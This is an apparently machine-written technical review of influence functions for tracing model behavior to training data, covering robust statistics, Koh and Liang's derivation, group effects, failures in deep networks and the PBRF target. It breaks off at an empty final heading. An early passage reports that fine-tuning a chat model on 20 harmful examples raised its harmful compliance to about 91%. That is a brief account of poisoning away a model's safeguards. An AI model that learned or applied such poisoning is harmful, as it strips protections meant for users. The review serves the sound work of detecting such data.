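# Reliability of influence functions for explaining and predicting the behavior of large models

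## What an influence function estimates, 1974 to 2019

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find out how much a single observation can change a fitted result. Machine-learning researchers took it up in 2017 to trace predictions back to training examples, and since 2023 they have applied it to large language models. It is one form of training data attribution, which is any method of scoring training examples by their contribution to something a trained model does. The output being traced is called the query, and it can be a single sentence or a set of outputs that share some trait.

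A model uses its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training examples. A language model's loss on a passage is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step down that slope. The slope changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes this curvature around the trained parameters. The loss climbs steeply when the parameters move in some directions and barely changes when they move in others.

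Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that text consists of example prompts and responses.

During training, the model acquires dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. These result from the data and training procedure that developers choose, and some are unwanted. A very small amount of data can be enough to produce one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama 2 on 20 harmful prompts with harmful answers. This raised the success rate of a set of other harmful requests from 0.24% to about 91%, and the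 rate hardly changed when the researchers mixed the 20 examples with 230 harmless ones. The researchers knew which examples were responsible because they had added them. A developer who finds an ordinary model deceiving its users, and who worries about what goals it has learned, doesn't know which examples are responsible and would like a way to identify them.

A developer might want to explain a trained model's behavior by finding the examples that produced it, or to forecast before training what a model trained on a given dataset will be disposed to do. The influence function suits explanation directly because it contains the parameters of a trained model. To make a forecast, the developer has to use gradients from another model, or from an earlier stage of the same one, and assume that they apply to the model being forecast.

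Even explanation rests on a kind of prediction. In this literature, saying that an example produced a behavior means that a model trained without the example would have behaved differently. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, call this the predictive notion of attribution, as distinct from corroborative notions (finding material that supports an output) and game-theoretic ones (dividing credit among examples). The only direct way to check a predictive claim is counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again on altered data.

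### Origins in robust statistics

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reasonable when some of the data are wrong. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their mean is 4 and their median is 2.5. If a clerk types 1000 in place of 10, the mean jumps to 251.5 and the median stays where it was. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied this kind of sensitivity through a derivative. The idea is to treat an estimator T as a function of the whole distribution of the data, F, mix in a small proportion t of extra data at a point x, and see how fast the estimate moves:

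IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here δₓ is the distribution that puts all its weight on x. For the mean, the influence of x is x minus the mean, so the number 10 has an influence of 6 when the mean is 4. This influence grows without limit as x moves away from the mean, whereas a robust estimator has a bounded influence curve. Hampel used the curve to compare trimmed means, maximum likelihood estimators and others. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace precursors of the mathematics to work by Richard von Mises in the 1940s.

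Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, studied how far a fitted regression moves when one data point is removed. Cook showed that this shift can be computed from the full fit, without refitting the regression for each point. The shift depends on the point's residual (its distance from the fitted value) and on its leverage v, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the point's inputs are unusual. The formula divides by 1 − v, so a point with high leverage can move the fit a long way even with a modest residual.

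Cook applied the measure to economic data from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 had the most influence: deleting it would move the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. The largest studentized residual was for 1956, which had much less influence, so a search for outliers alone would have picked the wrong year. For linear regression, the effect of deleting a data point can be calculated exactly, but most later uses of influence functions have had to approximate it.

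### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. They wanted to know the leave-one-out effect, which is how much a model's output would change if it were retrained without one training example. Retraining once per example is far too slow, so they estimated the effect from the model trained on all the examples.

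Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z at parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize the altered objective:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each example carries a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n deletes z altogether. At any minimum the gradient is zero, which means that the new parameters satisfy

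∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

The next step is to rewrite this equation around the old parameters. Write Δ for the shift θ̂(ε) − θ̂, and H for the Hessian of R at θ̂. To first order in Δ,

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. The product of ε and Δ is a small number times a small number, so the derivation drops it. What remains is easy to solve:

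Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the estimated movement of the parameters. To get the movement of an output f, such as the loss on a query, multiply by the slope of f:

f(θ̂(ε)) − f(θ̂) ≈ −ε ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With ε = −1/n, the estimated effect of deleting z is 1/n times the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example gradient. If f is the loss on the query, a positive result means deleting z would raise the loss, so z was helping. Some papers report the effect of adding weight to an example and others the effect of removing it, so their sign conventions differ.

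The example gradient is the push that z exerts on the parameters, and it is large for examples that the model fits badly. The query gradient shows which parameter changes affect the output. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training points. The same push moves the parameters only a little in directions where the rest of the data constrain them tightly, and much further in directions where the loss is flat. Because of the inverse Hessian, a training example's influence can differ sharply from its similarity to the query. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they found training images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognize another 7.

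The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) is zero, that the Hessian H has an inverse, and that the change is small enough to justify dropping the small terms. Koh and Liang also assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian, because their losses have flat and downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a stable inverse, but this also changes what the formula estimates.

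### A worked example

The mean of four numbers is a one-parameter model that can be checked by hand. Fitting θ to 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)² gives their mean, θ = 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The gradient for an example z is θ − z, which is −6 for the number 10. Deleting 10 should therefore move θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. In fact, the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so θ moves by −2.

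Now suppose the query is the loss at a test point of 3. At θ = 4, that loss is ½ and its slope is 1. Multiplying the slope by the estimated shift gives a predicted fall of 1.5, which is impossible because it would make the squared error negative. The loss actually stays at ½, because θ moves from one unit above the test point to one unit below it. The same calculation for each of the four numbers gives the following.

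| Number removed | Predicted shift of θ | Actual shift of θ | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

The estimate has two separate errors. First, every predicted shift of θ is three quarters of the true one, because the derivation dropped the term for the curvature removed with the deleted example. Each of the four examples contributes a quarter of the curvature here. Cook's exact formula keeps this term, dividing the predicted shift of −1.5 by 1 − ¼ to get the true shift of −2. Second, the formula approximates the test loss with a straight tangent line, while the real loss is a curve that turns upward again after 3.

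Both errors shrink when the change is small. If the dataset holds 100 copies of each number, the mean is still 4, but the predicted shift in θ from deleting a single 10 is now −6/400, or −0.01500, and the true shift is −6/399, or −0.01504. The predicted change in the test loss is −0.0150, and the actual change is −0.0149. These estimates are accurate enough for most purposes, but adding up 100 of them does not give the effect of deleting all the 10s together. The sums are −1.5 for the parameter and −1.5 for the test loss, the same wrong predictions as before, while the true changes are −2 and 0.

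### Checks and uses in 2017

Most of Koh and Liang's experiments tested influence functions under favorable conditions, removing one example from a large training set. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

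They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps and needed damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. This was encouraging, but they measured the actual changes by removing each image and continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch. Later work on deeper networks found much worse agreement.

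The same paper reported several uses:

- Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish and agreed on a test image of a fish. For one of them, a support vector machine, the helpful training images were mostly fish that looked similar pixel by pixel. For the other, a large image network with all but its top layer frozen, some of the most helpful images were of dogs.
- They built a faulty hospital dataset. Of 24 children in it, 3 had returned to hospital after discharge, and the researchers deleted 20 of the others, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The resulting model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such error, the 4 children left in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not exposed the problem.
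- In a spam filter with 10% of its labels flipped, checking the emails with the greatest influence on their own loss repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss, or checking at random.
- By altering one training image in ways invisible to the eye, they flipped the frozen network's prediction on 57% of 591 test images that it had classified correctly.

The hospital case comes closest to tracing a disposition. Inspecting the model's parameters revealed nothing about its unwanted behavior, but the influence scores identified the training data responsible. However, the model was a logistic regression with 127 features, and only four training examples had any meaningful influence on the query. Koh and Liang left open the question of larger changes, such as the effect of all the patients from one hospital.

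### Groups of examples

That open question matters for dispositions such as flattery, which a model seldom learns from one text. Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this practice in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regressions on five datasets. For each dataset they assembled 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose examples shared a feature, lay close together, or all had a strong influence on the same test point.

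The sums did better than they expected. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two lists put the groups in the same order. The predicted sizes were often far off, and were generally too small except for groups whose removal should lower the test loss. The table above shows the same pattern. Its predictions rank the four numbers correctly by their effect on the test loss, but they understate the three increases and include a decrease that does not happen.

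To explain the pattern, Koh and colleagues used an older estimate, the Newton step. It uses the Hessian of the data that remain after the removal, so it keeps the curvature term that the influence function drops. It is exact for a quadratic loss and gives −2 in the worked example. On their datasets the Newton step was very accurate in most settings, so nearly all of the influence function's error came from the missing curvature. The Newton step takes far more computation, because each group needs its own inverse Hessian, while the influence function uses the same inverse for all groups.

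Koh and colleagues also proved that influence functions do not always rank groups correctly. When a group consists of identical copies of one point, the influence function underestimates the group's effect on a test prediction by a factor that depends on how much of the curvature in that direction comes from the group. The factor is large when few similar points remain, and it can differ between groups. In the hundred-copy dataset, two summed predictions are equal in size, but the true effects differ threefold. The prediction for deleting all the 10s is −1.5 and the true effect is −2, while the prediction for deleting all the 1s, 2s and 3s is +1.5 and the true effect is +6. On synthetic data, the researchers built groups for which the influence function and the Newton step had opposite signs. The high correlations they found are therefore not guaranteed for other datasets and models. The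 underestimates might be worst for a disposition that the model learns from a single batch of data, since little else in the training set would constrain the parameters once that batch was removed.

The sums also predicted the effects of groups that arose naturally, though better in one dataset than in another. The first dataset concerned whether a chemical causes a disease, and its labels came from simple rules supplied by people. Koh and colleagues treated the texts labeled by each rule as a group, and the summed influences ranked the rules by their effect on the test loss just as retraining did, with a rank correlation of 1. In the second dataset, which concerned whether one sentence follows from another, they grouped the examples by the paid worker who wrote them. The rank correlation with retraining was lower, 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker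 had contributed did not predict the worker's influence.

Later researchers have tried to correct the sum. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order term for the movement of the parameters, which improved the correlation with actual effects for linear models. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this method still uses a straight-line approximation for the query. Their correction adds the curvature of the query's loss, which introduces a term for each pair of examples in the group. Two near-duplicates push the parameters the same way, so their term is large and the estimate no longer counts their shared effect twice. In the worked example, the correction changes the predicted effect on the test loss from −1.5 to −0.375. The true effect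 is 0, and the remaining error comes from estimating the parameter shift as −1.5 instead of −2. Across six pairings of dataset and model, the largest a small image network, their estimates tracked retraining substantially better than plain sums did.

A sum of influences can also be accurate and still explain little. If three 2s and one 10 are deleted from the hundred-copy dataset, the predicted shifts cancel exactly, and the mean does stay at 4. But the total of zero doesn't show that deleting the 10 lowers the mean while deleting each 2 raises it by a smaller amount. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effects of a group's members differ and found that the usual estimate tends to be less accurate when they differ more. They propose splitting a group into clusters whose contributions add up to the original total, which at least shows the opposing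 effects.

Rubinstein and Hopkins have since explained why the Newton step does so much better. They analyzed logistic regression with d normally distributed features after the removal of k examples out of n, with k and d both far smaller than the square root of n. For randomly chosen groups, the error of the Newton step grows like kd/n², while the gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows like (k + d)√(kd)/n². With 100 times as many features as removed examples, the influence function's error is about ten times the Newton step's, ignoring constants and logarithms. Large language models are far from meeting the conditions of this proof.

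### Measures of reliability

The most direct measure of an influence function's accuracy is agreement with leave-one-out retraining, as in the digit experiments of Koh and Liang, because retraining measures the effect that the formula estimates. This is harder to use for a large model, because each comparison requires a full training run and the effect of one example among millions can be smaller than the random variation between two runs on the same data.

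Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a measure that uses bigger changes to the training data. To compute it, one draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS for one query is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, and a method's LDS is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough.

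The six possible pairs of the four numbers give a small example of the LDS. Each number's score is its predicted effect on the loss at the test point of 3 when it is present, which is −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and +1.5 for 1, 2, 3 and 10. The scores correctly rank the three pairs that contain 10 as having the highest losses, and put them in the right order. They put the other three pairs in reverse order, because adding up scores cannot capture a loss that falls and then rises. The LDS is 0.77, so a respectable score is possible even when the subsets with the lowest loss are ranked wrongly. The LDS also compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure how accurately the size of an effect is predicted. Random subsets are also rather unlike the coherent groups that someone tracing a disposition would want to remove.

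A third approach is to test whether a method recovers data already known to be responsible for a behavior. Using their 20 harmful examples, Li and colleagues measure accuracy, which is how often the top-ranked example is harmful, and coverage, which is the share of harmful examples that appear among the top c, where c is the number of harmful examples in the training set. This test takes little compute and resembles the task a developer faces, but it assumes that the planted examples caused the behavior.

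Sindlinger and colleagues check that presumption by retraining. They set aside all the training texts that contain some property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, train one model with those texts and another without them, and confirm that only the first has learned the property. Then they check whether the influence scores rank those texts highly. The test is fair only if the model learns the property from particular examples rather than from many texts in combination. Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions and facts that plausibly meet this condition, but acknowledge that a model may still pick up a property by generalizing from other material. It is much harder to say which texts to set aside for a broad disposition such as flattery.

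## Failures in deep networks, 2020 to 2023

For several years, Koh and Liang's small digit classifier was one of the few deep networks on which influence functions were known to agree with retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on progressively larger networks and found that most of the agreement disappeared. Other researchers then asked whether the fault lay with the estimates or with the retraining used to check them. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks, so it does not directly test large language models, but the causes of disagreement that researchers found are general.

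### The comparison with retraining

Basu and colleagues trained each network, chose a test example and computed the influence of the training examples on its loss. They then removed selected training examples one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and correlated the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. Retraining from scratch took too much computation for most of the networks, but where they tried both methods, the correlations were similar.

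"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tests the method on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. A network for this task can be small enough to compute and invert its Hessian exactly, which rules out errors from computational shortcuts. The network had a single hidden layer of five units and was trained with and without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to the training loss. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

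The next test used the digit network, which was trained on a tenth of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential images agreed with the results of retraining, as Koh and Liang had found. The agreement was much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the influence scores, so accurate estimates at the top of a ranking don't show that the rest are accurate.

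Basu and colleagues then tested deeper networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were LeNet, an early network with 44,000 parameters, and much deeper ones from the VGG and ResNet families. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The rank correlations were as follows.

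| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
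| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each figure is based on one test image and 40 removals. With so few removals, a rank correlation below about 0.3 is hard to tell from chance, and small differences between cells mean little, but the decline from the small networks to ResNet-50 is still clear.

The largest test used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test photographs, the correlations over the 50 most influential training images were below 0.15. Some of those images looked like sensible explanations, such as a red wolf and a dingo for a kit fox, but the kit fox's list also included an iguana and an African elephant.

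Basu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on groups of training examples, and did not find the high correlations that Koh and colleagues had found for groups in logistic regression. For a ResNet-18, the correlations across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes.

### What changed the accuracy

**Depth and width.** On Iris, influence estimates became less accurate as Basu and colleagues added layers, with a considerable drop by eight layers. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature in the steepest direction, rose with depth, and they suggested that this made the straight-line approximation worse. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022)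 found no strong relationship between depth and any source of error on a digit classifier, and the error of the straight-line approximation shrank as the network got wider. They measured differences in the network's outputs, not rank correlations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they do make it doubtful that size alone causes the loss of accuracy.

Weight decay can improve influence estimates, but not reliably. In a deep Iris network, raising the weight-decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Bae and colleagues also found that weight decay reduced the mismatch. In the digit network, however, factors above 0.01 made the estimates worse, and three of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10 did better without weight decay.

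The Hessian of a large network is too big to store or invert, so researchers use a stochastic approximation. It estimates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, using curvature from randomly sampled training examples. Basu and colleagues compared this approximation with the exact calculation on the Iris dataset. The approximation lowered the correlation between estimated influence and the results of retraining only slightly, though the drop was larger in deeper networks. The approximation explains only part of the error, because the exact calculation also fails.

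In the digit network with weight decay, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on which test image was the query, so validating the method on one query doesn't show that it works on another. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already found that results for a single query can also change after a tiny alteration. When they imperceptibly altered photographs of roses and sunflowers without changing the predicted label, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. They attributed this to the network's own sensitivity, not to an error in the influence formula.

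### Why flat directions cause errors

The Hessian can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature of the loss along it. A large λ means a steep valley, a λ near zero means flat ground, and a negative λ means that the loss curves downward. Let a be the component of the query gradient along a direction, and b the component of the example gradient. Ignoring the sign and the factor 1/n, the influence is a sum over all directions:

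influence = Σ ab / λ

Because each term is divided by λ, a direction with hardly any curvature can dominate the sum. Suppose ab is 1 in a steep direction with λ = 10, and 0.01 in a flat direction with λ = 0.001. The steep direction contributes 0.1 and the flat one 10. If the flat direction's true curvature is 0.002, a difference that would be easy to miss, its contribution falls to 5.

Damping adds the same positive number to every λ. Damping of 0.01 reduces the flat direction's contribution from 10 to 0.91, and damping of 0.1 reduces it to 0.1, the same as the steep direction's, which barely changes. The choice of damping therefore determines how much the flat directions count, and this can change the ranking of the training examples. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) inverted the exact Hessian of a small image network and found that slight changes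 in damping greatly changed the scores.

Real networks have many flat directions. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports a large concentration of Hessian eigenvalues at zero in a VGG network, and attributes it to the mismatch between 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images. So few images leave most directions unconstrained. Weight decay helps because it raises every eigenvalue, as damping does. Unlike damping, it is part of the training loss, so it restrains both the retrained model and the influence estimate in the same way.

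Negative eigenvalues give contributions the wrong sign, because the formula then gives a step toward a maximum along that direction instead of a minimum. A direction with λ = −0.005 and ab = 0.01 contributes −2. Damping of 0.006 raises the curvature to 0.001, which is positive but so small that the contribution becomes 10. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, found that the large negative eigenvalues present at the start of training vanish within the first 1% of steps. Some negative eigenvalues can remain, however. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report a ResNet whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while their damping was around 0.0001. Damping large enough to cancel that eigenvalue would far exceed the curvature in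 nearly every other direction, leaving something close to a plain product of gradients.

Critics had often blamed the failures on non-convexity, meaning that the loss has many valleys. Schioppa and colleagues proved that non-convexity is less of an obstacle than it seems. If no eigenvalue is exactly zero, then near any point where the gradient vanishes there is a matching point for the slightly reweighted loss, and the formula correctly gives the direction to it. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point. They tested this by reducing the weight of single training examples and continuing to train with the data in a fixed order. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes then fell quickly and stayed near zero.

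### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to the Iris dataset, where small networks come closest to meeting the method's assumptions. They repeated each experiment 50 times from different random starting parameters and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the accuracy of the influence estimates. The largest eigenvalue rose with network size, as Basu and colleagues had reported, but accuracy did not fall with it. Epifano and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier work. They agreed that weight decay helped.

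This is a useful correction but not an exact replication. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer of each network and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last layer is much like fitting a logistic regression, however deep the network is. That alone might explain why depth made no difference. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that influence estimates were much less accurate for larger networks, and only a small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation.

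Their main argument was that these low correlations don't prove that the estimates are wrong, because the test has faults of its own:

- Rank correlation can mislead. They show two cases that both score about 0.85, one in which the estimates follow the true changes closely, apart from scale, and one in which they deviate widely.
- Continued training may not stay in the same valley. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after a removal, but on MNIST it jumped about, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum.
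- The effect being measured shrinks as the dataset grows. The weight of one example, 1/n, is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST.

Basu and colleagues had seen the last problem on ImageNet. As a control, they trained the network for two more passes through the full training set. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes like these can easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training photographs.

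The random choices made in training are another source of noise. K and Søgaard measured true leave-one-out effects by retraining a small network on 1,000 images of 0s and 1s, then repeated the measurement from different random starting parameters. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only about 0.04. If the true effects vary this much between runs, no estimate computed from a single model can match them all. K and Søgaard recommended averaging scores over several models.

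Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether each training image's true effect on each test image stood out from random variation between training runs. They used ten runs with the training image and ten without. For a two-layer network trained on 150 digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the starting parameters varied, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied, but rose to 0.37 with a third layer and to 0.79 for a vision transformer, a larger and more complex type of network. A few pairs had consistent effects, and they advise trusting attribution only for those.

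Retraining more models can reduce the noise, but according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number needed to measure one example's effect grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. If the effect is inversely proportional to the dataset's size and the noise stays the same, a dataset ten times as large needs about a hundred times as many models.

### Estimator or yardstick

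The estimator clearly causes some of the failures. The scores depend on an arbitrary damping value, flat directions magnify small errors in curvature, and the stochastic approximation adds more error. Noise cannot explain all of the failures, because when Nguyen and colleagues averaged both the influence scores and the true effects over many models, the averages still did not correlate.

The validation procedure caused the instability between random initializations, as well as the changes in ImageNet loss when no training examples had been removed. The low ImageNet correlations are therefore weak evidence against influence functions, though they don't support them either. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where the validation procedure fails.

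In other cases, the disagreement comes partly from the retraining. Along the flat direction with λ = 0.001, for example, the formula gives the shift that training would eventually reach, but gradient descent moves slowly. At a step size of 0.01, the 7,500 steps of retraining that Basu and colleagues used on Iris would cover only about 7% of the distance. The estimate and the retrained model would therefore disagree widely even if the formula gave the eventual shift exactly. Bae and colleagues concluded that the two measure different quantities. They replaced leave-one-out retraining as the benchmark with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which keeps the model close to its original outputs and parameters.

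## What the estimates approximate instead, from 2022

Bae and colleagues built a sequence of models to find out why influence estimates disagree with retraining. The first is a network retrained from scratch without one example, and the last is the influence estimate. Each model differs from the one before it in a single respect, so the distance between neighbors measures how much that difference contributes to the disagreement.

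### Five parts of the disagreement

- The warm-start gap lies between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the trained ones. A large network has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where training starts.
- The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal is equivalent to penalizing the squared distance from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that resists moving.
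- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped short of a minimum. Continued training then improves the fit to all the remaining examples, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the missing one.
- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient instead of computing it exactly.

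Bae and colleagues reserve "error" for inaccuracies of calculation, which come from linearization and the solver, and use "gap" for a difference between the answers to two different questions. For each network, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time and measured the average distance between neighboring models' outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
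|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, digits | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| VGG13, digits | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
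| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The figures are comparable only within a row, because output scales differ between tasks. In every neural network, the three gaps account for nearly all of the disagreement. Calculation errors make up about 5% of the total in the transformer, the only language model in the set, and less than 1% in the other networks. These figures are for deleting a single example. When Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened.

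### The PBRF objective

The PBRF removes the three gaps by changing the target. It gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θₛ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ denotes the trained parameters, whether or not they had converged, and yᵢ(θ) is the model's output on training example i. As before, setting ε to −1/n removes z from the training set.

With a negative ε, the middle term favors parameters that fit z less well. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near θₛ. The sum at the front keeps the outputs on the training data near their old values. It measures each change in output with a Bregman divergence:

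Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. The divergence is how far this loss lies above its tangent at the old output yₛ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and never negative for the usual losses, which are convex in the output. For the squared error ½(y − t)², the label t cancels and the divergence is ½(y − yₛ)². Minimizing the sum is therefore like training on the same inputs with the model's own old outputs as the labels. So θₛ is the exact minimum when ε is zero, even if the original training was unfinished.

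Repeating the derivation of the influence function for this objective gives

Δ ≈ −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

where I is the identity matrix. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but not the curvature of the network itself. It has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive λ makes the sum invertible. Researchers had been using this formula as a convenient substitute for the true Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the point made by Bae and colleagues, that the formula is the exact influence for the PBRF and only looks like an approximation when compared with retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target, and a survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions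 of the original derivation.

The four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show how far these targets can differ. Suppose training stopped at θ = 3.5, before reaching their mean of 4, and the number to delete is 3.

| Procedure | Shift of θ from 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Finish training on all four numbers | +0.500 |
| Finish training without the 3 | +0.833 |
| PBRF, no damping | +0.167 |
| Influence estimate, no damping | +0.125 |
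| PBRF, λ = 1 | +0.071 |
| Influence estimate, λ = 1 | +0.063 |

Of the 0.833 shift, 0.5 comes from finishing the training and 0.333 from removing the 3. The PBRF has the advantage of leaving out the effect of further training. But it gives only half the effect of the removal, because it uses the push that the 3 exerts at 3.5, which is half as strong as at 4.

### What agreement with the PBRF is worth

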